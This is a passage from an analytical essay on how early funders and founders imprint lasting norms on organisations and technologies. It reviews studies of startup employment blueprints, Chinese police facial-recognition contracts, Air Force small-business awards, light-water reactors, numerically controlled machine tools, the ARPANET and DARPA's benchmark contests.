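The other 70 founders mixed elements of these. Baron, Hannan and Burton explain in *Labor Pains* (2001) that two researchers coded each transcript separately and then compared their results. They coded unclear answers as the engineering option, so engineering may be less common than the table suggests. If a founder gave a vague answer and a chief executive gave a precise one, the firm could also appear to have changed its blueprint when it had not.

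Founders were describing events from several years earlier, and they could have adjusted their accounts to fit how their firms turned out. This is less likely because founders' blueprints predicted how heavily a firm was staffed with managers and administrators when the researchers visited, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. If people had been describing their firms as they were at the time of the visit, the chief executives' blueprints should have been the better predictor.

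The same result is good evidence of imprinting, since the firm's structure followed the founder's ideas rather than those of the person in charge. But a delay could produce the same pattern, because a new chief executive may need years to replace the managers a predecessor hired. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), an earlier study of 100 of the firms, found that the founder's model also affected which personnel policies a firm adopted, when it adopted them, and how soon it hired a full-time personnel manager.

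Of 156 firms with complete interviews, 75 had changed their founder's blueprint on at least one of the three points. The typical firm was about six years old in the early rounds of visits. If firms changed at a steady rate, this implies roughly a 10 per cent chance of change each year, and about a third of firms would still have their founder's blueprint after ten years.

The type of blueprint made some difference. Seven of the 11 commitment firms kept theirs, compared with 25 of the 49 engineering firms. Twelve engineering firms had become bureaucracies, while no commitment firm had.

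### What followed a change of blueprint

Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, examined whether changing its blueprint made a firm more likely to fail. Of the 154 firms with the necessary data, 28 failed. They counted a firm as failed if it closed, disappeared without trace, or sold itself in circumstances that business reporters and analysts described as a failure. For comparison, they looked at firms that had replaced their leader with an outside chief executive, another large disruption.

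They measured the hazard of failure, the chance that a firm still operating at a given moment fails soon afterwards. Compared with firms that neither changed their blueprint nor brought in an outsider, firms that changed only the blueprint had about 3.3 times the hazard, firms that did both had about 3.1 times, and firms that only brought in an outsider had about 0.9 times.

These estimates are imprecise because only 28 firms failed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for changing only the blueprint runs from about 1.2 to 9 times the hazard. For only bringing in an outside chief executive, which 18 firms did, it runs from about one-sixth to nearly five times. Changing the blueprint probably did raise the risk of failure, but the evidence that it was riskier than bringing in an outsider is much weaker than it appears from the two headline figures.

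Hannan and colleagues also note that none of the commitment firms failed, but there were only 11 of them. If every firm in the study had the same 18 per cent chance of failing, all 11 would survive by luck about one time in nine.

The next test compared growth in stock-market value among the 42 firms that listed their shares after joining the study. Firms that had changed only their blueprint grew about 5 per cent a month more slowly than firms that had changed nothing. Firms that had changed their blueprint and brought in an outsider grew 3 per cent a month more slowly, while bringing in an outsider alone had no clear effect.

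Hannan and colleagues calculate that after three years a firm with a stable blueprint would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that had changed its blueprint. This is too high by their own estimates, because in their statistical model a firm with a higher value grows slightly more slowly, which narrows any gap as it opens. Including that effect reduces the ratio to about 3.6, which is still very large.

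Changing the blueprint had no clear effect on whether a firm listed its shares, although Hannan and colleagues had predicted that it would make listing less likely.

Changing a firm's blueprint could do damage by causing experienced staff to leave. Baron and colleagues had usable staff turnover figures from 101 firms, which lost an average of 13 per cent of their employees a year. Turnover was higher in firms whose blueprint had changed, and it rose with the number of points on which the blueprint had changed.

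The researchers' model predicts turnover of about 7 per cent for a firm that changed none of the three points and about 21 per cent for a firm that changed all three, a difference of 14 percentage points. They report a difference of only about 4 points because they analysed the square root of the turnover rate, then squared the difference between the two predictions instead of squaring each prediction before subtracting.

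The people who left seem to have been mostly long-serving. For each point of the blueprint that changed, the share of employees with at least five years at the firm was about 5 percentage points lower, and the share who had joined in the past six months was about 5 points higher. These comparisons control for the firm's recent turnover. Baron and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because they knew how long the remaining staff had served but not who had left.

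Firms that changed their chief executive also lost more staff, but most of this association disappeared once the researchers accounted for the blueprint. Employees seem to have minded new employment terms more than a new chief executive. Baron and colleagues suggest that employees may even find a change harder to accept from the founder who made the original promises. Turnover was somewhat higher when the blueprint changed under a firm's first chief executive than under a later one, though the difference could be due to chance.

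### Whether the changes caused the trouble

A firm may change its blueprint because it is already in difficulty. Michael Hannan, one of the project's leaders, made this point to Rigoglioso (2007), who reported on the research for Stanford's business school. To cut costs, firms often changed how they managed employees, and investors sometimes pressed them to impose tighter controls when money was short.

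This could reverse the meaning of the failure result. Suppose healthy firms have a 10 per cent chance of failing and never change their blueprints. Troubled firms have a 40 per cent chance of failing if they keep their blueprints and a 30 per cent chance if they change them. They all change. A researcher would find that firms with new blueprints fail three times as often as the rest, even though the change saved some of them.

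Hannan and colleagues reply that they recorded each blueprint change before the failure or fall in value it was supposed to explain, so failure cannot have caused the change. They also looked for factors that predicted which firms changed and found only industry, revenue and age, which they had already taken into account. In the turnover study, controlling for layoffs, legal trouble and financial turmoil did not weaken the link between changing the blueprint and losing staff.

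The share prices are better evidence. On the day they listed, firms that had changed their blueprints were worth about as much as comparable firms that had not, and their value grew more slowly only afterwards. If the change had been a symptom of a weakness that investors could see, investors should have paid less for the shares from the start. Managers may have known about problems that investors did not, but these firms were at least healthy enough to sell shares to the public.

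Changing a blueprint therefore likely did some harm of its own, though probably less than a threefold increase in failures. Few managers would choose a change they expected to hurt the firm, so many must have underestimated the harm or thought they had no choice.

The harm could still be a one-off effect of switching, such as losing people who know how everything works, or it could recur each year because the firm has a worse blueprint. Only the first would be a sign of lock-in. Slower growth that continues for three years after a firm goes public fits either explanation.

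If bureaucracy were a worse way to run a technology firm, firms should suffer when they adopt it and benefit when they abandon it. If the change itself does the damage, firms should suffer in both cases. Hannan and colleagues looked for particular changes that improved performance and found almost none. The one apparent exception was that firms that abandoned the star model were more likely to go public.

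Turnover was more sensitive to the direction of the change. A firm that moved from the star model to bureaucracy lost many more people, while one that moved from bureaucracy to engineering lost fewer than if it had not changed. Each of these results comes from a single firm, so they are closer to anecdotes than to statistics. Moves from engineering or a mixed blueprint to bureaucracy were more common and also raised turnover, but by less than the move from star to bureaucracy.

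The Stanford project has a more basic limit as evidence about first customers, because it measured founders' ideas about employees, and those ideas came largely from places the founders already knew. Among firms in medical technology and research, 42 per cent began with the star model, which resembles a university laboratory, compared with under 2 per cent of firms in other industries. An early customer could have a similarly lasting influence only if it affected something employees cared about as much as the terms on which they joined.

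### Revising an imprint

Firms changed their blueprints most often when their leadership changed. Of the firms whose founder was still chief executive, 64 per cent had kept all three points of the original blueprint, compared with 24 per cent of those where someone else had taken over. But the founder's departure did no measurable harm when the blueprint stayed the same, which suggests that a firm can keep its founder's ideas after the founder leaves.

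Kimberly and Bouchikhi (1995) studied the history of a French computer company, which Wang and Xie also mention, and concluded that its successive chief executives tended to keep the values it had formed early on. We can't judge from one company how common this is. A firm that values continuity may also choose successors who already share its values, so those values could survive even if every successor felt free to change them.

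Later investors may also gradually replace part of the imprint that a firm's founders left. Baron and colleagues found that firms whose chief executives favoured bureaucracy were more likely to have venture capital, and had usually had it longer. Staff turnover also rose with the years since a firm first took venture capital, but this link mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for the current chief executive's blueprint. Their explanation is that investors help young firms adopt formal procedures and fill senior posts, and that some early employees leave as a result.

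This evidence weakens the idea that whoever pays first has a permanent advantage. A firm founded around one source of income may change a lot when it takes on another, but may lose experienced people in the process.

Political change is a harsher test because it can remove every firm's old surroundings at once. Wang and Xie cite a study of Lithuanian companies by Kriauciunas and Kale (2006). Under Soviet planning, the state had decided what these companies made and arranged its distribution. They then had to find customers in a market. The stronger a company's socialist imprint, the less likely it was to succeed in changing what it knew about running its operations.

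The Lithuanian case is hard to explain by continuing incentives, since the planners who had rewarded the old methods were gone. The companies all lived through the same change, but those with a weaker imprint were more likely to adapt.

Organisations with a social purpose have imprints too. According to Wang and Xie, Kimberly's 1979 study found that American welfare institutions founded before the Second World War were oriented towards rehabilitation, and those founded afterwards towards production. The comparison is relevant to any organisation that starts with a mission and later needs revenue, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. But Kimberly's study, like Boeker's, compares institutions of different ages, and differences in funding or in the people they served could explain why the two groups differed.

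### How quickly imprints fade

Researchers have no common measure for how strong an imprint is or how fast it fades. Some effects grow, as in the study of semiconductor founding teams, while others seem to persist through a change in their source. According to Wang and Xie, Ellis and colleagues (2016) studied several generations of entrepreneurs and found that the conditions of the time mostly determined how entrepreneurial the first generation was, while later generations took after the first. The original conditions no longer acted directly, but people kept passing on some of their effects.

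An effect can also reverse as firms get older. Swaminathan (1996) found that firms founded in very difficult conditions were more likely to fail at first and less likely to fail later. Selection would produce this pattern even if the firms learned nothing from hardship. Suppose half the firms in a group are weak and a hard first year destroys most of the weak ones. The survivors will have a low failure rate because most of them were strong from the start.

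The published research may also make imprints look more common than they are. Wang and Xie conclude that scholars have widely established that imprints exist but know less about how they work. They describe effects of founding conditions on company networks, foreign expansion, patents and the Paris Opera, which has features dating from the reign of Louis XIV, but no study that looked for an imprint and failed to find one. Researchers who find no imprint have less to publish, and a historian is unlikely to write about an early practice that a company soon dropped.

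The Stanford project did report some failures of this kind. Baron and colleagues expected turnover to stay lower in firms whose first chief executive had been there longer, because such a leader would have had more time to establish a way of working. The effect was weak and lost statistical significance once they controlled for other differences between the firms. Hannan and colleagues classified each firm's business strategy, such as inventing new technology, improving existing technology or keeping costs down. Neither the founders' initial strategy nor the one the chief executive was following was systematically related to whether a firm failed, listed its shares or grew in value.

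## Statistical studies of firms whose customer is the state

Boeker's comparison of chipmakers could not fully separate the effect of a first customer from the effect of a firm's age. Economists have reduced this problem in other industries by comparing firms that received state money with similar firms that did not, or by comparing similar firms that received different kinds of contract.

Simply comparing state suppliers with other firms would be misleading, since governments choose whom they pay. Suppose firms with police contracts release 12 products over three years and other firms release six. If the police picked firms that were already growing twice as fast, the contracts may have changed nothing. Researchers get closer to cause and effect when they compare suppliers with firms that followed the same trend before the contracts, or with applicants that narrowly missed one. Such comparisons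 give an idea of what would have happened without the state's money, which a single case history cannot do.

The economists count products, patents, investments and contracts, which measure the quantity and direction of innovation but not norms. A firm may make more software for shops after working for the police without adopting any police practice. To show that it had adopted one, a researcher would need evidence about how the firm works or what its products do.

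### Police video and facial recognition in China

Chinese police forces buy facial-recognition systems from private firms, which gives the firms access to police video. One contract, signed in Heilongjiang Province in August 2018, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examined whether such access helps firms make products for other customers.

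The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and searched for the firms' names in almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 1,100 of the firms had at least one contract. For 919 of them, the first contract came from a public security agency, usually a police department but sometimes a border force or a city management office.

The researchers could not see how much video each firm received, so they used the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that the local authorities had bought by the time of the contract. They called a contract "data-rich" if this number was above the median and "data-scarce" if it was below. Cameras per resident matter because an algorithm learns more from many images of the same face.

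To measure innovation, they used the register in which Chinese firms must record new software and major upgrades. They labelled 13,000 products by intended customer by hand, then trained a neural network to classify the rest. Its labels matched the human ones about 72 per cent of the time, so some "commercial" products are probably misclassified.

The study then measured how each firm's output changed after its first contract and compared the change between the two groups. Every firm had won a police contract, with the money, reputation and contacts that come with it. The groups differed most clearly in the amount of video.

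Three years after a data-scarce contract, a firm had released about 5.8 more commercial products than expected from the general trend, compared with about 7.7 more after a data-rich contract. A firm good enough to win any police contract might have grown anyway, so only the difference of 1.9 products (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9) is good evidence about the effect of the video.

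Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products than data-scarce ones. Before their first contract, the firms had released an average of 9.4 commercial and 7.8 government products. The video therefore seems to have shifted their output towards government products even as it increased their commercial output, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the shift.

The firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, but their output had not been growing faster before the contract. The result also held when the researchers excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they excluded contracts from a firm's home province, where it might have political connections. It also held among subsidiaries whose parent company had already worked for the government, so another contract would add less to their reputation.

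### How data gathered for one customer reaches another

A firm might reuse police data by training an algorithm on video from street cameras, perhaps along with images labelled with people's names. The algorithm might learn to follow a face from camera to camera, or to match a face against a database. The firm then adapts it for a chain of shops that wants to follow customers around its stores and predict what they will buy. The shops' software works better because of the police video, even though the shops never receive it.

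Beraja and colleagues describe the firm's two lines of work with a pair of production functions:

- commercial software = *F*(state data, private data, shared tools, staff on commercial work)
- government software = *G*(state data, private data, shared tools, staff on government work)

A police contract has two opposite effects on a firm's commercial work. It takes away engineers, who cannot work on police and shop systems at the same time, but it adds video data that can improve both. Theory alone cannot predict which effect is larger, but the estimates suggest that the added data mattered more in this industry.

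Firms might also have learned to handle large datasets, which would help them even if they never reused the police video. They did release more software for storing and transmitting data after data-rich contracts. But when the researchers controlled for how much of this software a firm had made before its contract, the contracts' effect on commercial products barely changed. The researchers conclude that the data, or algorithms trained on it, helped directly, though they cannot tell which the firms reused. They suggest that satellite images and health records could have similar effects.

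This is good evidence that a data pipeline built for one customer can influence products for another. It is less clear whether norms carry over too. Street cameras record people who have not agreed to pose, so the video is well suited to training software that tracks people without their cooperation. Firms with data-rich contracts released more software for recognising faces in video. If their products for shops also track people more often than other firms' products do, police work may have given them a lasting habit of building covert surveillance.

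But shops have their own reasons to want covert tracking. The best baseline would be the commercial software of firms that never had a government contract, which are the great majority. If their shop products track customers as often as those of firms with police contracts, the contracts explain how well the software works but not why it tracks customers.

The results also cannot show whether the state's influence continues after a firm stops working for it. The researchers measured what happened after a firm's first contract, including the effects of any later contracts that the first one helped it win. Firms with at least one contract had about 26 on average, so many were probably still working for the state when the researchers counted their commercial products.

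### Unrest and police purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined why the police buy facial-recognition AI and whether it helps them keep control. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database built on news coverage, to local purchases of the software. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

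A fast-growing city could have both more protests and more money for software, so the researchers used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On days when people are protesting somewhere in China, local thunder or rain affects whether people in a particular city also protest, but it has little other effect on police orders for software months later. Using only the unrest that the weather predicted, the researchers estimated a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

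The software seems to have reduced unrest. An extra standard deviation of past police purchases of AI reduced the effect of protest-favouring weather on unrest by about a quarter, though this estimate is imprecise. Facial-recognition systems bought by other public bodies, such as banks, hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that well-run cities simply had both more technology and less unrest.

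Firms benefited too, releasing about 11 additional products, five of them commercial, in the two years after a first police contract that followed high unrest. To find out whether police work mattered more than other government work, the researchers compared these firms with firms whose first contract came from a non-police government body in a place with similar unrest. The police suppliers released 5.5 more commercial products. When the researchers controlled for firm size and contract value, this gap fell to 2.0 and could be due to chance. When they used the weather to predict unrest, the gap was 3.2 products without those controls and 1.6 with them, and neither result is likely to be due to chance.

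Beraja and colleagues see a possible cycle in which AI strengthens an autocratic government and the government's purchases produce better AI. If this cycle exists, it is sustained mostly by continuing incentives. The police would keep buying the software because it helps them, and firms would keep serving the police because it is profitable. The cycle may also limit itself, because unrest leads to purchases that reduce unrest and so remove one reason to buy more.

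State demand could also pull firms away from what other customers need. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), an earlier version of the study of police video, included a theoretical model in which a surveillance state's purchases speed up growth but distort innovation. *AI-tocracy* tested for such a distortion and found that contracts after unrest led to at least as much commercial software as police contracts in calmer places. But a count of products would not detect a change in what they do, such as a shift from unlocking phones for their owners to following shoppers.

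### Narrow and open competitions in the US Air Force

The US Air Force pays small firms for research through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal programme that began in 1982. The Air Force traditionally specified what it wanted in great detail, for instance a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two types of competition.

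Three evaluators score each application independently, and the available budget determines how many of the highest-scoring applicants win. A regression discontinuity design compares firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it. These firms are likely to be very similar, so the award itself probably explains any later gap between them. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before. The researchers followed them until January 2023.

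| Outcome after the decision | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning a specified award | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 points | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 points | +11.8 points |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 points | +8.9 points |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 points | −0.7 points |

Open awards did much better on the first three outcomes, even though they were worth about $50,000 each and specified awards about $150,000. None of the effects of specified awards is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. These awards may have done no harm, but there is no sign they helped firms find investors or produce patents.

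Before applying, 9.7 per cent of applicants to open competitions had raised venture capital, compared with 2.3 per cent of applicants to specified competitions. This difference between applicants does not seem to explain the whole result. Among 507 firms that had previously applied to specified competitions, winning an open award raised the chance of a later patent by about 11 percentage points and the chance of a defence contract outside SBIR by about 16 points. The effect on venture capital was smaller and less certain.

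The last row of the table is the evidence for lock-in. Some firms, which critics call "SBIR mills", win SBIR awards repeatedly. This could be because they are the best applicants or because earlier awards help them win later ones. Comparing firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost can test this, because the two groups were about equally good when they applied. If the narrow winners go on to win more awards, the first award must have helped them. Howell and colleagues suggest that it may have given them a reputation or allowed them to hire staff who specialise in such contracts.

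The 9.3-point effect on repeat awards could be due to chance, but data from 2003 to 2016 make it more credible. Across 14,743 applications to specified competitions, winning raised the probability of more than one further award by 5.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 9 points.

Narrow topics may not be the cause of these repeat awards. Some specified topics were broader than others, and the effect of winning on patents was about 7 percentage points better for the broader ones, but there was no clear difference in repeat awards. Narrow topics may therefore discourage invention while something else about the programme keeps firms coming back. Open competitions could also develop regulars in time. Almost all of their applicants in 2020 were new to the programme, but the competitions were only two years old.

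Howell and colleagues call this dependence on repeat awards "lock-in". It is weaker than the lock-in that would fix a norm, because the Air Force was still paying the firms. A firm that applies for its tenth award may be unable to do anything else, or it may have found a reliable source of income. Researchers would need to see what such firms do when the awards stop to know which is true. The awards also didn't always influence firms early on, since about half of those in the main sample were more than four years old when they applied.

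Open awards made larger defence contracts more likely and did not make firms less dependent on the military. Anduril, which makes military software and hardware, won its first US government contract in an open competition in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in contracts from the Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command. The open competition gave the firm more freedom over what to offer but did not change who its customer was.

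### Wartime research and later clusters of invention

The US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for applied research during the Second World War and closed in 1947, so any effects of its funding can be studied over a longer period and after the original funder had gone. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) used data on all the inventions the office funded to study where Americans invented things afterwards, and in which fields.

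"America, Jump-Started" finds that wartime funding from the Office of Scientific Research and Development created clusters of technology firms and inventors across the United States, and that high-tech entrepreneurship and employment grew in those places. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the technologies the office had funded. The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* gives the example of Route 128 outside Boston, the country's leading technology district before Silicon Valley, which probably would not have developed as it did without the wartime research.

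The temporary programme's effects lasted three decades, which Gross and Sampat attribute mainly to agglomeration, the advantage firms gain from being near one another. Engineers and employers attract each other to a district, so each arrival makes it more attractive to the next. This is Arthur's mechanism of increasing returns applied to places.

Other causes could have contributed. A wartime office in a hurry has good reason to fund places that already have strong laboratories, and those places might have grown without the money. The Cold War also brought new military spending on research soon after the office closed, so the state remained an important customer in many of the same fields.

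Even if the wartime contracts explain all of the later growth, their lasting effect was to concentrate people and knowledge in certain places and fields. An electronics firm near Boston in 1970 could hire engineers whom wartime research had drawn to the area and still not adopt wartime secrecy or the military's way of choosing projects. A historian would have to examine the firm's contracts, product designs and testing methods to find out whether it had adopted either.

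## Technologies whose first buyer was the military

Historians have studied several technologies that the US armed forces paid for first, comparing what the military wanted with what civilians later got. These comparisons are limited because each technology has only one history.

### Light-water reactors

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away its heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more uranium atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. In the 1950s engineers were also developing reactors cooled by gas or liquid sodium, and reactors moderated by graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Today more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors use light water.

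Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) uses the history of light water reactors to illustrate the theory of increasing returns. In Cowan's account, people considered the design inferior to its rivals, but it came to dominate largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it.

Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, had Westinghouse develop a reactor cooled by pressurised water and General Electric one cooled by sodium. Water cooling suited a submarine because it allowed a compact reactor, whereas leaking sodium reacts violently with water. The water-cooled *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* entered service in 1957, but it had trouble with leaks, and the Navy soon replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one.

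Light-water reactors moved from ships to power stations mainly because the design was ready. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled a planned aircraft carrier reactor. It also wanted a civilian power station quickly, to show that the United States led the world in peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Commission gave the job to Rickover, whose team adapted the carrier design. The station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in December 1957. The commission was also paying for experiments with four other designs, but none had a naval programme behind it.

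General Electric and Westinghouse then sold light-water plants to electricity companies at fixed "turnkey" prices, starting in 1963. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), both companies lost a lot of money on the 14 turnkey plants, but the low prices led many utilities to underestimate what a nuclear plant would cost. These utilities then ordered plants without a price guarantee. Utilities had ordered most of today's plants before anyone had real figures for building and running the earliest commercial ones. The rush to light water is therefore weak evidence of which design was best.

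The main objection to Cowan's account is that light water had real advantages. Water is cheap, engineers had worked with steam for over a century, and a compact reactor can be cheaper to build. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, but the United States already had large enrichment plants. Britain, France and Canada began with designs that could run on natural uranium. The American enrichment plants were a military legacy too, but they were built for the bomb and would have existed without the submarine.

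The rivals to light-water reactors had their own advantages. Gas-cooled reactors can run hotter and so turn more of their heat into electricity, and Canada's heavy-water reactors can refuel without shutting down. No comparison is quite fair, because light-water reactors had received much more money and engineers had much more practice with them.

France had its own working gas-cooled reactors but switched to light water in 1969, mainly because its state electricity company expected light water to be cheaper. Light water may have been cheaper because it was the better technology, or because fifteen years of American spending had lowered its cost. Canada kept its heavy-water design and has used it commercially for decades, so light water was not the only workable choice.

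On the four-part test, the Navy's order came early, the first large civilian plant descended from a naval design, and light water remained the standard after utilities became the industry's main customers. There is also some evidence that switching away from light water was costly. American utilities ordered several large gas-cooled reactors from General Atomic in the early 1970s but later cancelled the orders. The one large plant the company had already begun, Fort St Vrain in Colorado, closed in 1989 after frequent breakdowns. New types of reactor often break down at first, and the Navy had paid to fix many of light water's early problems.

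American licensing rules also developed around light-water reactors, and anyone proposing another design had to work out which rules applied. In 2019 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write rules that would fit any type of advanced reactor, more than sixty years after Shippingport opened.

This is good evidence of path dependence but weaker evidence that the choice was a mistake, because nobody knows whether a different reactor would have been better with the same investment.

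### Numerically controlled machine tools

Until the 1950s, skilled machinists usually guided the machine tools that cut metal. Under numerical control, the machines instead follow coded instructions, originally from punched tape. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that the US Air Force, rather than manufacturers trying to cut costs, created the market for these machines. In his account, industry rejected equally promising methods because they left skilled workers in control of production.

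One of those methods was record-playback, which General Electric developed in 1946 and 1947, according to a teaching summary of Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*. A machinist in effect programmed the machine by making the first part by hand while it recorded the movements, which it then repeated. Numerical control instead starts from a mathematical description of the part, so someone in an office can write the program and the person at the machine may only have to load it.

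The Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959, and the military spent $62 million on development alone. The Air Force had a technical reason to prefer numerical control to recording a machinist's movements, since modern aircraft needed parts with complicated curves that a machinist could hardly cut by hand. But the developers underestimated how much machinists knew and assumed that programming would be easy. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms.

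The Air Force therefore had to promote them. It paid for machines in its contractors' factories, and in the mid-1960s it made a film for senior managers called *Modern Manufacturing: A Command Performance*. In the opening, as Noble describes it, a manager sketches a part at his desk and barks an order into a microphone, and a computer turns his words into commands for the plant. The Air Force clearly thought managers would like the idea of more control over production.

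It is disputed whether they got it. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, objected that aerospace plants were not typical. Programming and cutting had become separate jobs there, but those plants had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines. The usual owner was a "job shop", a small workshop that makes parts to order, and Kuttner thought that workers there gained skills. He had a business interest in the technology, but James Fallows, who had reviewed the book and admired its history, also thought its claim that automation almost inevitably deskills workers was overstated.

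Cheap electronics supported Kuttner's view. From the 1970s, microprocessors made controllers small and affordable, and many let the operator write or correct a program at the machine. Numerical control remained in use, but workshop owners could now choose who did the programming and no longer had to adopt the division of labour that the Air Force's contractors had built around it.

Companies could also make plenty of money from the machines without the Air Force's help. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* found that industries more exposed to computerised tools between 1970 and 2010 raised their output per worker and employed fewer production workers. Union members were shielded from the job losses, so the machines' effect on workers depended partly on their bargaining power. The study measured jobs and output, so it doesn't show how much say machinists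 had over their work.

Noble's case is convincing on the first two parts of the test and weak on the others. The military paid early, and the early machines suited large aerospace contractors. Numerical control then spread because it was profitable, and the part of the system that affected workers most was fairly easy to change once controllers became cheap.

### The ARPANET and the internet

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, paid for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet developed. ARPA was part of the Department of Defense, but it gave researchers unusual freedom. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) describe how J. C. R. Licklider ran the agency's early computing programme from 1962 to 1964 on the principle "Fund people, not projects!" MIT received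 a $2.2 million grant in 1963, and leading researchers there, at Stanford and at Carnegie Mellon then received large annual grants with few conditions for decades.

ARPA was paying for expensive computers at many universities, and it built the ARPANET so that researchers at one could easily use the machines at another. The first two computers on the network exchanged a message in October 1969. The popular story that ARPA built the network to survive a nuclear attack confuses it with one that Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, designed in the early 1960s. Baran's network would have kept working after an attack by breaking messages into small blocks and sending them by whatever routes remained, but nobody built it.

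The ARPANET's designers learned from Baran's work and from the British computer scientist Donald Davies, who had arrived at a similar idea with civilian uses in mind. The agency's leaders gave different accounts of their motives. Charles Herzfeld, who approved the first funding, denied that the aim was a command system that could survive a nuclear attack. Stephen Lukasik, director in the early 1970s, later wrote that nuclear command and control was among the reasons for funding the network. But the people who built it worked on sharing computers, and they gave it far fewer spare connections than Baran had recommended.

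The internet that grew out of ARPANET is open in ways that military networks usually aren't. Its technical standards are public, and new networks can join without changing how they work internally. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published the basic design in 1974.

This was probably possible mainly because ARPA left researchers alone. Graduate students wrote many of the early rules, in notes called "Requests for Comments" that anyone on the project could criticise. In 1983 the Department of Defense moved its operational traffic to a separate network, MILNET, and left the researchers on the ARPANET, which let the military keep its own practices without imposing them on everyone else. A civilian agency, the National Science Foundation, then paid for a larger network for universities, and by 1995 commercial companies had taken over that network's role.

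In the 1970s a university generally needed ties to ARPA's work to join the ARPANET, and both ARPA and the National Science Foundation restricted commercial use. The civilian internet became more open than either of these early sponsors had allowed.

The military fails the second part of the test here, because the network's norms came from its users. Those users mostly knew and trusted one another, so they built an email system that didn't check whether senders were who they claimed to be. Engineers have spent decades adding checks, which work well only if enough email providers adopt them. The first users of a technology may therefore have more influence than whoever pays for it, at least when the payer doesn't much care how they use it.

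### How machine learning got its benchmarks

The same agency, later renamed DARPA, became much more demanding in the 1980s. Its managers had often lacked the expertise to judge the AI research they funded. Koch and Peterson quote an official history in which managers gauged a project's progress partly by how nervous the speaker was and how other researchers in the room reacted. Then AI research fell short of what had been promised, and much of the funding ended.

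In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, proposed a different approach to speech recognition that became known as the common task method. The agency chose a task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and a way to score it, such as the share of words a program got right. Research teams developed their programs on shared data. DARPA then tested the programs on new recordings and ranked the results. The winner received the grant, and every team had to share its methods.

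According to Koch and Peterson, Sears wanted an immediate measure of the return on DARPA's investment. The linguist Mark Liberman, in the obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010), thinks DARPA adopted the method mainly to persuade sceptics that this programme would be different. In 1969 John Pierce, an influential executive at Bell Laboratories, had accused speech researchers of living on "glamour" and "deceit", and most American work on the general problem had stopped. The two motives are compatible, since ranking the contractors gave DARPA evidence to show the sceptics.

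Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. A team from Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a statistical model that learned from data. The statistical model won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams joined. Many linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not changed their minds.

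DARPA did not invent the method. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had used it since the 1970s, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces similar principles to a 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. The same work argues that DARPA had the authority and resources to turn the method into a norm. That seems right, because only a major funder could make rival groups accept the same test.

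The method soon spread beyond DARPA's programmes. Researchers at Bell Laboratories released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became one of the most famous datasets in machine learning. Academic conferences began to host contests without DARPA, some of them sponsored by companies. Leading conferences eventually came to expect most papers they accepted to achieve the best score on some benchmark.

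Most of this happened because benchmarks are useful. Liberman points out that a shared task gives newcomers the data they need to start and lets funders see gradual progress. Researchers who had complained that the tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten later used the method when no funder required it, much like the newcomer in the Tern example. This suggests that they had a continuing incentive to use it.

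Companies have their own reasons to keep benchmarks. The book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes chief executives telling shareholders their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

A better case for lock-in is that scoring became narrower. In the early years of machine learning, papers often included a "learning curve", which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so favors programs that learn from little data. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced these curves. Koch and Peterson argue that once a paper's importance depends on beating the best score, the safest choice for a researcher is to make a small improvement to the current best-scoring method.

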